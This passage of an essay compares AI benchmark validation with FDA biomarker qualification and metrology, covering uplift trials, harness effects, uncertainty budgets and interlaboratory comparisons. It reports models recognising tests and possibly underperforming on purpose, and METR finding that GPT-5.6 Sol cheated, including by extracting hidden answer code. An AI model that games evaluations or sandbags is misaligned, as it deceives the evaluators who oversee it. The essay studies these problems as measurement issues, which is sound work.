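A test with perfect questions and grading may still not measure what its name suggests. In the largest study of this problem, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half of the benchmarks were supposed to measure a concept, such as reasoning or harmlessness, whose definition was vague or contested. Only 16 percent of the 445 used statistical tests to compare models.

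The review covered published papers, so it shows how well researchers justified their benchmarks. A poorly justified benchmark may still be a good test, but that matters little for qualification, because the applicant has to supply the justification. Many of the 445 benchmarks would have trouble getting past the letter of intent, in which the applicant must already explain what the tool measures and why anyone should believe it.

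In the sample context of use, the concept that the virology test must measure includes more than knowledge of virology, because the developer wants to know whether the model can help an untrained person do laboratory work. Caban distinguishes several kinds of evidence that would bear on this. One is whether the questions sample all of the concept or only the part that is easy to test on paper. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces a set of 100 routine tasks, raises this doubt about laboratory benchmarks in general, observing that everyday work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, which benchmarks built from figures chosen for scientific papers may miss.

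Other evidence should show that the score correlates with other measures of laboratory help and is reasonably independent of abilities unrelated to biology. The second condition may be hard to meet. The METR post notes that many benchmark scores appear to be highly correlated across domains. If a model's law score could predict its virology score, the test would mostly be measuring general ability. The test might still be useful for the decision about safeguards, but the applicant could no longer claim that it was useful because it measured virology.

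### Predicting the outcome

The number of extra heartbeats after a heart attack is a well-known medical example of a measure that passed every check except the last. People who have had a heart attack often develop extra, irregular heartbeats, and those with many are more likely to die. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors inferred that the drugs would prevent deaths and prescribed them widely. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this inference in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already been shown to suppress. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that, over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of these two drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

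The heartbeats were measured correctly, and the extra beats did predict death in patients who took no drugs. But changing this proxy did not change the outcome as expected. AI developers face the same problem when they train a model to do better on a biology test, or treat a higher score as proof of greater danger, because the score may have changed without a corresponding change in the outcome.

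The outcome in the sample context of use is what an untrained person can do in a laboratory with the model's help. Researchers call the extra ability that AI gives people "uplift". Hong, Kleinman and colleagues measured uplift directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing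 a virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 people without it (6.6 percent). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 percent and 12 percent. On the written test, the latest models scored between 55 and 61 percent without human help, more than twice the experts' average.

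The result does not rule out that AI helped. There were only nine successes across both groups, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between their success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. That range is compatible with AI cutting success by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rate they observed, they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds.

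The trial's other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they devised after seeing how few people had finished. It put the benefit for a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. CAST, with 89 deaths, showed that a proxy had misled doctors. This trial supports a weaker conclusion, that a very high written score did not bring the large improvement informed people expected.

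The reason it did not is still in dispute. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that some skills are easier to learn by watching. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image. But participants who used the models more heavily did no better at cell culture, so lack of use cannot be the whole explanation.

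*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later analysis of the participants' conversations by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, puts more of the blame on the models, which it found frequently gave incorrect advice. SecureBio and the think tank RAND published it in November 2026. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method of assembling them, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that the models often produced wrong sequences in the DNA task. If bad advice is the main reason for the lack of uplift, the written test failed partly on coverage, because models that outscored virologists on its questions gave bad advice on questions beginners needed to ask. SecureBio wrote the virology test and has some interest in its reputation, but this finding does not obviously improve that reputation.

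The trial also tested models that companies have since replaced. Hong and colleagues warn against using its result as a worst-case estimate, and better advice from newer models could produce a different result. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also written for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that inexperience is weak protection because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the beginners without AI managed the cell-culture task, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult.

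The trial tested only models with high scores, so even with more participants it could not show that the virology score predicts uplift, as qualification would require. To show that, researchers would have to give different participants weak, middling or strong models and see whether the benefit rises with the score. The sample context of use rests mainly on the claim that models below the threshold offer little help, which the trial could not test because all its models were above the threshold.

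The METR post puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, similar to that of leading biology benchmarks. Most of that is fixed, so adding another model for the same participants to use is fairly cheap, but adding a separate group for each model would cost more. If 5 percent of people succeed without AI, a standard calculation shows that the trial would need roughly 430 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 10 percent. Researchers could use fewer people by counting intermediate steps instead of completed tasks, but the applicant would then have to show that progress through the steps is a good proxy for completion.

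Official methods for such studies are still being developed. On 24 November 2026, CAISSI, as NIST's AI testing centre was by then called, published the first draft of a guide, NIST SP 2400-801. The notice, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for "super intelligence", invites comments until 22 February. Before then, applicants planning uplift studies and reviewers judging them have no final NIST guide to use.

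### A model without a single intended use

A drug treats particular conditions, and the kidney panel is used for one purpose in one kind of trial. A general-purpose AI model may both write software and discuss virology, so critics can reasonably ask how anyone could state its context of use.

The FDA has had to answer a version of this question because drug companies use AI models to produce evidence about their drugs. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025), sets out seven steps. The company defines the question it wants to answer, defines the model's context of use, assesses the risk of relying on the model, plans how to establish its credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate. Credibility here means evidence-based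 trust in the model's performance for a particular context of use. The greater the risk, the stricter the assessment should be. The FDA issued the draft for comment, and it does not bind companies.

Under this approach, the context of use depends on the question being answered. A company that used one model both to predict how a drug moves through the body and to sort reports of side effects would have to make a separate case for each use. The virology example is an even closer match because the tool being qualified is the test, and a test used to decide about biological safeguards has a definite purpose even if the model can do many things.

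Two features of the FDA's draft limit what AI evaluators can borrow from it. In the draft, the AI model is the measuring instrument, whereas an AI evaluation measures the model itself. Each company also makes its case only for its own submission, so the process doesn't produce a qualified tool that the next company can use.

The objection still has some force in another form. If every decision needs its own context of use, somebody has to decide which decisions matter, and a risk that nobody thought of will have no test. Caban cites an analysis of almost 195,000 benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Qualification makes individual tests more trustworthy, but a model could pass every qualified test and still be dangerous. The FDA also has clinical trials, which may reveal harms that no biomarker was designed to detect.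 For AI, the nearest equivalent is monitoring after release, when some of the harm may already have occurred.

### A model that recognises the test

AI models sometimes respond differently when the input looks like a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Toxicology tests on rats do not have this problem, because a rat's kidney functions the same way whether or not a pathologist will examine it later. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish between tests and real use, and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves more cautiously in a test, the result is a poor guide to its behaviour in real use.

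How much it matters that a model can recognise a test depends on the context of use. A test of whether a model will follow harmful instructions is highly vulnerable to this, because the model may behave well whenever it detects that it is being tested. A test of knowledge is less vulnerable, since recognising the test does not supply the answers, but the model could still give worse answers than it is capable of giving. Under the sample context of use, a low score allows a developer to release a model without extra safeguards, so an artificially low score is the error that matters most.

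An applicant could try to rule this out by training a copy of the model on similar questions with known answers. If a small amount of training produces a large jump in the score, the original score probably understated the model's knowledge. The applicant could also compare scores on exam-style questions with scores on the same questions embedded in ordinary requests. Neither check is conclusive, because a model might recognise the embedded questions as a test too.

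Models are less likely to recognize an uplift trial as a test. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, real beginners working with real cells sent the models requests for eight weeks, and those requests would be hard to distinguish from any biology student's questions. This is a further reason to check written tests against such trials, much as researchers checked the urine markers in rats against the kidney tissue itself. But nobody can run a realistic trial of whether a model would help with an actual attack, and a test of an agent working alone has no human participant to make the setting real.

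Qualification would therefore have to depend on which models the applicant had tested. Even if an applicant showed that 2025 models answered the virology questions as well as they could, later models might not, particularly if models are getting better at recognising tests. A body that qualified AI evaluations would need the power to withdraw a qualification, as the FDA can, and would probably have to use it far more often than the FDA does.

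## What would make a benchmark score traceable, and how uncertain is it?

A bathroom scale's reading is traceable because a chain of comparisons connects it to the kilogram. A score of 70 percent on a reasoning benchmark has no such chain, because reasoning ability has no unit or reference standard. AI scores may still be able to be traceable, since engineers have long made traceable measurements of properties that have no meaning apart from the test. These are a better model for a benchmark than measurements of mass.

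### Quantities that a test procedure defines

To measure the hardness of steel on the Rockwell C scale, a machine presses a diamond cone into the surface with a small force, then with a much larger one, then with the small force again. It records how much deeper the cone sits at the end than it did after the first push. The hardness is 100 minus one point for every 0.002 mm of extra depth, so a cone that ends up 0.08 mm deeper gives a hardness of 60. Using a different cone or force would measure a different quantity, so the result includes the letter C.

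The octane number of petrol describes how well it resists knocking, a form of uncontrolled burning that can damage an engine. A laboratory runs the petrol in a standard test engine and finds the blend of two pure fuels, isooctane and heptane, that knocks to the same degree. The octane number is the percentage of isooctane in that blend, so petrol that matches a blend containing 95 percent isooctane has an octane number of 95. The test has two versions. The "motor" method uses a higher engine speed and a hotter mixture than the "research" method, and ordinary petrol often scores about ten points lower on it. Both numbers are correct because an octane number is defined by the method used to measure it.

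Traceability for such quantities depends on a fixed procedure, reference items and calibrated equipment. The procedure specifies everything known to affect the result. The reference items are steel blocks of certified hardness, or the two pure fuels. The equipment measures force, depth, speed and temperature, which do have units, so ordinary calibration chains cover them. A laboratory that has documented all this can relate its result to those of other laboratories.

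### The counterparts in AI testing

For an AI benchmark, the fixed procedure would consist of a versioned task set, a fixed harness and written grading rules. The counterpart of the steel block would be a reference model that is never updated and whose score on the test is published with its uncertainty. A laboratory would test a new model only after reproducing the reference model's published score.

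METR's work shows why task sets need version numbers. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Its estimates for existing models changed, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. METR named the new version Time Horizon 1.1, and anyone who compares estimates without checking the version could mistake a change in the test for a change in a model.

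A reference model is hard to freeze if a company hosts it. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, put 100 simple questions about compass directions to GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 times through Microsoft's interface and 90 times through OpenAI's. The average scores, 83.3 and 84.0 percent, differed by a small but statistically significant amount, although the documentation suggested that the versions were the same. When the researchers fixed the random seed, only a small model running on their own computer always repeated its answers. A reference model should therefore be one that laboratories can download and store together with the software that runs it.

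Thermocouples drift when they get very hot. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) describes one, built by the UK's National Physical Laboratory, that contains a small metal ingot. When the ingot melts, the reading stops rising for a while. Because the metal's melting point is known independently of the thermocouple, the laboratory can use it to correct the drift. Running a frozen model beside each new one would also reveal drift, since a change in the frozen model's score would mean that the harness, the grader or the hosting had changed. But it would not provide a way to correct the drift, because the frozen model has no score outside the test to compare against.

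The comparison with hardness fails in other ways too. A steel reference block responds to the machine much as the steel under test does, but a two-year-old model used as a reference may be unable to use a harness feature that greatly helps a new one, so retesting the old model would not reveal a change in that feature. A model can also learn the test by training on its questions, which has no equivalent in steel. AI does have one advantage, since two laboratories can hold identical copies of a harness and verify this in seconds, whereas no two diamond cones are exactly alike.

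### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Its scoring compares the number of actions an AI system needs with the number people need. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model on the same hidden games, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The foundation had used two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

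The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The full results separate the two effects.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

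The choice of harness changes the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 80 at low effort. Scores vary by 45 points across effort settings with the Standard harness, but by only 3 with the other.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained how this could happen. It reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. By changing both behaviors, OpenAI raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra make OpenAI's account credible.

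ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same minimal conditions, while OpenAI wants tests to use the settings its customers get. The same conditions can still affect models unequally, because a model trained to keep its reasoning presumably loses more when the harness discards it. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores with labels, much as fuel laboratories distinguish research and motor octane numbers.

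The labels matter because people compare the numbers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. On that same harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent. That is still a very large improvement, but much of the rest of the published gap came from the harness.

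### Three time horizons for one model

A test procedure can specify everything except what counts as success. Metrologists call the resulting doubt definitional uncertainty, and it was the main problem when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model often cheated, which METR defines to include exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

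METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards the cheating attempts, the estimate is 71 hours. The interval widens to 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks have no data left. If METR counts cheating as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

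The first interval ends at 40 hours, well below both of the other estimates. The calculation is correct, but it runs after somebody has decided how to treat cheating, so it allows for chance in the tasks and not for doubt about that decision. A larger suite would not remove this doubt, because the choice depends on what the score is for. A company that wants software it can trust should count an exploit as a failure. Somebody worried about models breaking out of restricted environments may want to count exploits separately, since finding one takes skill, though not the skill the task was meant to test.

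METR instead used benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals in software and research tasks. It also believes that the rate of cheating depends partly on the prompts and the wording of the tasks, so a small change to the instructions could shift the time horizon. METR's capability update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that these capabilities were also "getting harder to measure".

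### An uncertainty budget for a benchmark score

Adel and colleagues stress that metrologists consider a measurement incomplete if it is reported without its uncertainty. AI researchers came to this view gradually. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) made the general case for reporting uncertainty and gave formulas for the error from using a limited number of questions. According to a paper by Atul Anand on benchmarks graded by AI models, others later applied these formulas to three popular benchmarks and found that many published differences between models were within the noise.

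An error bar of this kind covers a single source of uncertainty. An uncertainty budget lists every known source, states the size of each as a standard deviation (the standard uncertainty, u) and combines them. If the sources are independent, the rule is:

u = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + …)

The total is smaller than the plain sum because independent errors sometimes cancel. Laboratories usually multiply the total by a coverage factor, k, to get an expanded uncertainty. With k = 2, it covers about 95 percent of cases if the errors follow a bell curve.

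Suppose, as an invented example, that a model answers 70 percent of 200 questions correctly, with one run per question. The uncertainty from having only 200 questions is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. Scores from several harnesses that all satisfy the evaluators' written procedure have a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Experts have checked a sample of the grading, but the grader could still be too strict or too lenient overall by 1.0 point.

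| Source of uncertainty (percentage points) | 200 questions | 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of questions, one run each | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Choice of harness | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Grader error | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Combined | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Expanded (k = 2) | 7.9 | 4.9 |

The evaluators should report 70 percent, plus or minus 7.9 points. Increasing the number of questions from 200 to 2,000 would reduce the margin only to 4.9 points, because the last two sources of uncertainty do not shrink as questions are added. Even with unlimited questions, the margin would be 4.5 points. An error bar that covers only the sampling of questions is therefore more misleading on a large benchmark. It would show 6.5 points instead of 7.9 for 200 questions, and about 2 points instead of 4.9 for 2,000.

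When metrologists know the direction of an error, they correct the result for it and enter only the remaining uncertainty about the correction in the budget. They would treat the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified this way, because those tests rejected correct solutions and so pushed scores down. Evaluators could not sensibly report the 36-point gap between two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 as "plus or minus 18". When harnesses differ that much, they have to name the harness in the definition of the measurand. The 2.0 points in the illustration cover only the smaller choices that this definition leaves open.

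It is also easy to count run-to-run noise twice. An evaluator might want to add a line for it, but with one run per question, the 3.2 points already include it. The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer, 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, has two parts:

0.21 = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Suppose the model answers the same 70 percent of questions correctly on every run and always gets the others wrong. All of the 0.21 variance then comes from differences between questions. If the model instead has a 70 percent chance of answering each question correctly, all of the variance is run-to-run noise. The formula gives 3.2 points in both cases, and a single run cannot show which case applies.

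Repeated runs can separate the variation between questions from the noise within them, but they reduce only the noise. If the 0.21 divides equally between the two, five runs per question bring the first line of the budget down to √((0.105 + 0.105/5) / 200), or 2.5 points. Blackwell and colleagues found that three repeats were usually enough to make the average score reproducible to within 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they set the models to be as predictable as possible. Because they repeated the same questions, their result does not cover the uncertainty from choosing those questions.

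### Accuracy on which questions?

Whether the uncertainty budget should include the choice of questions depends on what is being measured. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) starts from this point. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all the similar questions the benchmark could have included. An evaluator can leave out the variance between questions when measuring how a model does on a particular set of 200 chemistry questions, but has to include it when estimating how good the model is at chemistry.

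The report compares three ways of calculating the uncertainty, using 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (a set of difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The simplest method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, this method makes the interval for benchmark accuracy much too wide. It gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy, and running each question several times makes that interval narrower. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

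The third method, a generalized linear mixed model, gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy. It estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. In a simple version:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Here p is the chance of a correct answer. If ability equals difficulty, p is 50 percent, and if ability is one unit higher, p is 73 percent. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve. This lets the results for all 22 models help estimate how hard each question is, which provides some of the extra precision.

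The estimates also provide information that an average score does not. The models averaged about 83 percent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one made up of word problems about small tables and the other asking whether arguments are logically valid. Across repeated runs, the models answered a given table question more consistently than a given logic question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. To get a more precise score, an evaluator should therefore add questions to the table task, while repeated runs would help more with the logic task. In GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty that the question writers assigned was only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the AI models.

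The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. NIST's claim holds when the statistical model is well specified, and evaluators can check only some of its assumptions. Estimates of generalized accuracy also depend on the benchmark resembling a random sample from a larger population of questions. Benchmark authors rarely draw such a sample. They write or collect questions they find suitable, and no formula can measure how far those differ from the questions they never considered.

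### Why more questions cannot correct a judge

AI models now grade many benchmarks whose questions have no single right answer. Suppose such a judge overrates long answers and gives a wordy system 0.3 points too many on every question. Averaging over 1,000 questions does not reduce this error. It distorts comparisons between systems unless the judge overrates every system equally. Statisticians call a bias that differs between systems an interaction between system and judge.

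Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the effect with about 350,000 judgments. On the three public benchmarks he studied, nine AI judges scored 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) from 0 to 5, and each judge scored every answer three times. With one run, the variance of the error in comparing systems is:

error = (system × question) / number of questions + (system × judge) / number of judges + remainder / (questions × judges)

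Each term in brackets, and the remainder, is a variance. The middle term does not contain the number of questions, so adding questions cannot reduce it. Anand then calculates a reliability coefficient, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between systems. With a single judge and unlimited questions, it can rise no higher than:

ceiling = system / (system + system × judge)

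Researchers conventionally want a reliability of at least 0.8. With all nine judges in the analysis, the ceiling on reliability for MT-Bench, a widely used set of conversation tasks, was 0.60, and an evaluator with 30 questions would need 25 judges to reach 0.8. But Anand had included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate. With only the six current models, the ceiling for MT-Bench rose to 0.798 and the number of judges needed fell to five, while the other three sets of questions passed 0.8 with a single judge. The existence of a ceiling follows from algebra that Anand acknowledges is standard, but its height depends on which judges are used.

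It depends even more on what the judges have to do. When Anand asked them which of two answers was better, instead of asking for a score, the interaction almost vanished and the ceiling rose to 0.986. This part of the study covered only 11 systems, but even the lower end of the interval, 0.934, was higher than any ceiling he had found for scores with the full panel. But the new format introduced an order effect, with a system winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. That is larger than the median improvement of 7.0 points in the 53 published comparisons of this type that he collected. Evaluators can remove most of the order effect by running every comparison in both orders.

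Anand also collected 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, all smaller than the smallest difference he thought the benchmark could reliably detect. He estimated that limit with his own scoring instructions, and MT-Bench's original ones performed somewhat better, so some of the 17 may be closer to detectable than they look. The paper is a preprint by a single author, and its judges came from only two companies. Even so, Anand is right that an evaluator with money for more grading should usually pay for a second judge before paying for more questions.

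Anand nearly missed part of the noise because a service that passed his requests to the models had stored their replies and returned an identical copy in 99.8 percent of the repeat runs. The judges appeared perfectly consistent until he checked the replies' ID codes.

### Errors that move together

The square-root rule requires independent errors. If two sources are correlated, with correlation r, their combined uncertainty is:

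u² = u₁² + u₂² + 2r·u₁·u₂

In the illustration, a harness that makes the model write longer answers might also make the grader more lenient. If the two errors always move together (r = 1), they contribute 3.0 points instead of 2.2, and the expanded uncertainty for 200 questions rises from 7.9 to 8.8.

Questions can be correlated too. If the 200 questions are about 40 passages, with five questions on each, a model that misreads a passage may get all five wrong. If the correlation within each passage is 0.5, a standard formula gives the effective number of questions by dividing 200 by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The benchmark is then equivalent to about 67 independent questions, and the sampling uncertainty is 5.6 points instead of 3.2.

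METR's time horizons show how much a shared error can matter. METR estimates how long each task takes a person, often from only a few attempts, and treats that time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post by ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in those times included. The confidence intervals became only 14 percent wider, because errors in many separate tasks largely cancel. But if METR's testers were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The exact figures need checking, because the post is pseudonymous and AI wrote nearly all of its code, but the contrast between the two results is what one would expect.

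An error shared by all the horizons can also be harmless, because multiplying them by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. However, METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would distort the trend as well, and the author could not test this.

For the same reason, evaluators can often compare two models more accurately than they can measure either one. If two scores each have a standard uncertainty of 3.9 points and their errors are independent, the difference has an uncertainty of 5.6 points. If both models answer the same questions in the same harness and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the uncertainty falls to 2.5 points. Harness effects cancel only to the extent that they are the same for both models. On ARC-AGI-3, better memory raised GPT-5.6 Sol's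 score by 25 points and Astra's score at maximum effort by 36 points. These figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different sets of games and slightly different harnesses, but they give little reason to assume that a harness effect cancels.

### Precise about the wrong quantity

A benchmark can have a flawless uncertainty budget and still lack construct validity, meaning that it measures the wrong thing. A narrow error bar may then make its score look more meaningful than it is.

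METR reports time horizons in hours, a unit that has an excellent chain of calibrations behind it but can still mislead as a measure of AI ability. Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that the time a task takes people is an uneven guide to its difficulty for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rises, while elsewhere it rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who reads equal steps on METR's chart as equal gains in ability will misjudge progress, even if the confidence intervals are narrow.

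A critical newsletter article, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark. It also argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI systems completing much shorter tasks in everyday work than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. The companies' data have weaknesses too, because employees choose which tasks to give an AI system, and their choices probably change as the systems improve. METR's chart and the companies' data may both be accurate but measure different quantities.

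This supports Perrier's view that what counts as an AI capability depends on the measurement operations people choose. The same is true of hardness, but engineers can still use Rockwell numbers because decades of evidence link them to wear and strength. METR's horizons would need similar evidence, from people and AI systems doing the same real work, before anyone could treat 11 hours on the test as 11 hours of office work.

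## Do different laboratories get the same result from the same AI test?

A laboratory's uncertainty budget leaves out any error that nobody there has thought of. Laboratories usually find such errors by having another laboratory measure the same thing. If the two results differ by more than the stated uncertainties allow, at least one laboratory has missed a source of error. Metrologists routinely organise these interlaboratory comparisons. AI evaluators have tried a few since 2024, and they soon found differences too large for their error bars to explain.

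### How a comparison works in metrology

*The Critical Role of International Comparisons in Global Metrology System* (Salzenstein, Wu and Pavlyuchenko, 2025) describes how national metrology institutes compare their measurements. A pilot laboratory chooses an object to circulate, called the travelling standard, and checks that it is stable and will survive the journey. It also writes a protocol that specifies the quantity to be measured, the procedure and how to report results. Each institute measures the object and submits a result with a full uncertainty budget, while the pilot laboratory keeps re-measuring the object to check for drift. The pilot laboratory then looks for outliers and calculates a reference value, the best estimate of the true value. The difference between an institute's result and the reference value is its degree of equivalence.

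The reference value comes from the participants' own results, because no better laboratory exists to supply it. In 2019, institutes compared their realisations of the kilogram under its new definition, which is based on a constant of nature. Their reference value was 0.0188 milligrams below the kilogram that the International Bureau of Weights and Measures maintains, and in a second comparison two years later the gap was 0.0152 milligrams. A reference value set this way will include any error that all the participants share.

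Proficiency testing uses the same procedure to judge ordinary laboratories. The organiser assigns a value to the item, withholds that value from the participants until they have reported their results, and sets the criterion for passing in advance.

### Scoring a laboratory

ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, distinguishes two kinds of agreement. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same people measure the same item with the same equipment over a short period. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories apply the same method to identical items. As variances, they are related by:

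reproducibility variance = repeatability variance + variance between laboratories

Suppose a benchmark score has a standard deviation of 1 point between runs in any one laboratory, and the laboratories' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 3 points. A single result from a randomly chosen laboratory then has a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2 points. Averaging more runs from one laboratory reduces the variation between runs but leaves the 3-point variation between laboratories unchanged.

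Organisers of proficiency tests commonly score each laboratory with a z-score:

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / σ

Here σ is the spread the organiser considers acceptable for the test's purpose. A z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score of 3 or more in either direction is unsatisfactory, and anything in between is a warning.

The Eₙ number also takes account of the uncertainty that the laboratory claimed:

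Eₙ = (laboratory's result − reference value) / √(U²(laboratory) + U²(reference))

Each U is an expanded uncertainty. If a laboratory reports 62 ± 5 and the reference value is 70 ± 4, then:

Eₙ = (62 − 70) / √(5² + 4²) = −8 / 6.4 = −1.25

The laboratory fails because the absolute value of its Eₙ exceeds 1. If it had reported 62 ± 8, its Eₙ would have been −0.89 and it would have passed with the same wrong answer. A laboratory cannot improve its z-score by claiming more uncertainty. If σ is 3 points, z is −2.7 in both cases.

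### Accreditation and mutual recognition

A customer who needs a measurement usually can't organise a comparison of laboratories, so they rely on accreditation. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires competent staff, impartiality, suitable methods, traceable equipment and an evaluation of uncertainty. Laboratories must also monitor the validity of their results, including by comparison with other laboratories where possible. A national accreditation body inspects the laboratory and accredits it for named tests, so accreditation to measure lead in water doesn't cover any other test. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 17043, applies to the organisers of proficiency tests.

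Metrology institutes have had their own mutual recognition arrangement since 1999. An institute compares its measurements with those of other institutes, shows that its quality system meets ISO/IEC 17025, and submits a list of what it can measure and how accurately. Institutes in its own region and then in other regions review the list before it goes into a public database. The other signatories recognise the institute's calibration certificates, so an exporter does not need to have the same instrument recalibrated abroad.

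### The same model, three scores

The closest equivalent to these comparisons in AI comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its pilot exercise just before its first meeting. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one open model, Llama-3.1 405B, using two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. The Network reports in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* that the aim was to learn about joint testing, so it did not matter that the benchmarks were old and probably too easy.

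One of them was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore scored 89.9 percent, Britain 94.8 and America 96.4, although Singapore and America had used the same eight examples. The teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how the software extracted the final answer and how much text it allowed the model to write. After the corrections, Singapore scored 96.2 percent. The standard deviation between the three laboratories fell from 3.4 points to 0.9, but three laboratories are too few to estimate it well.

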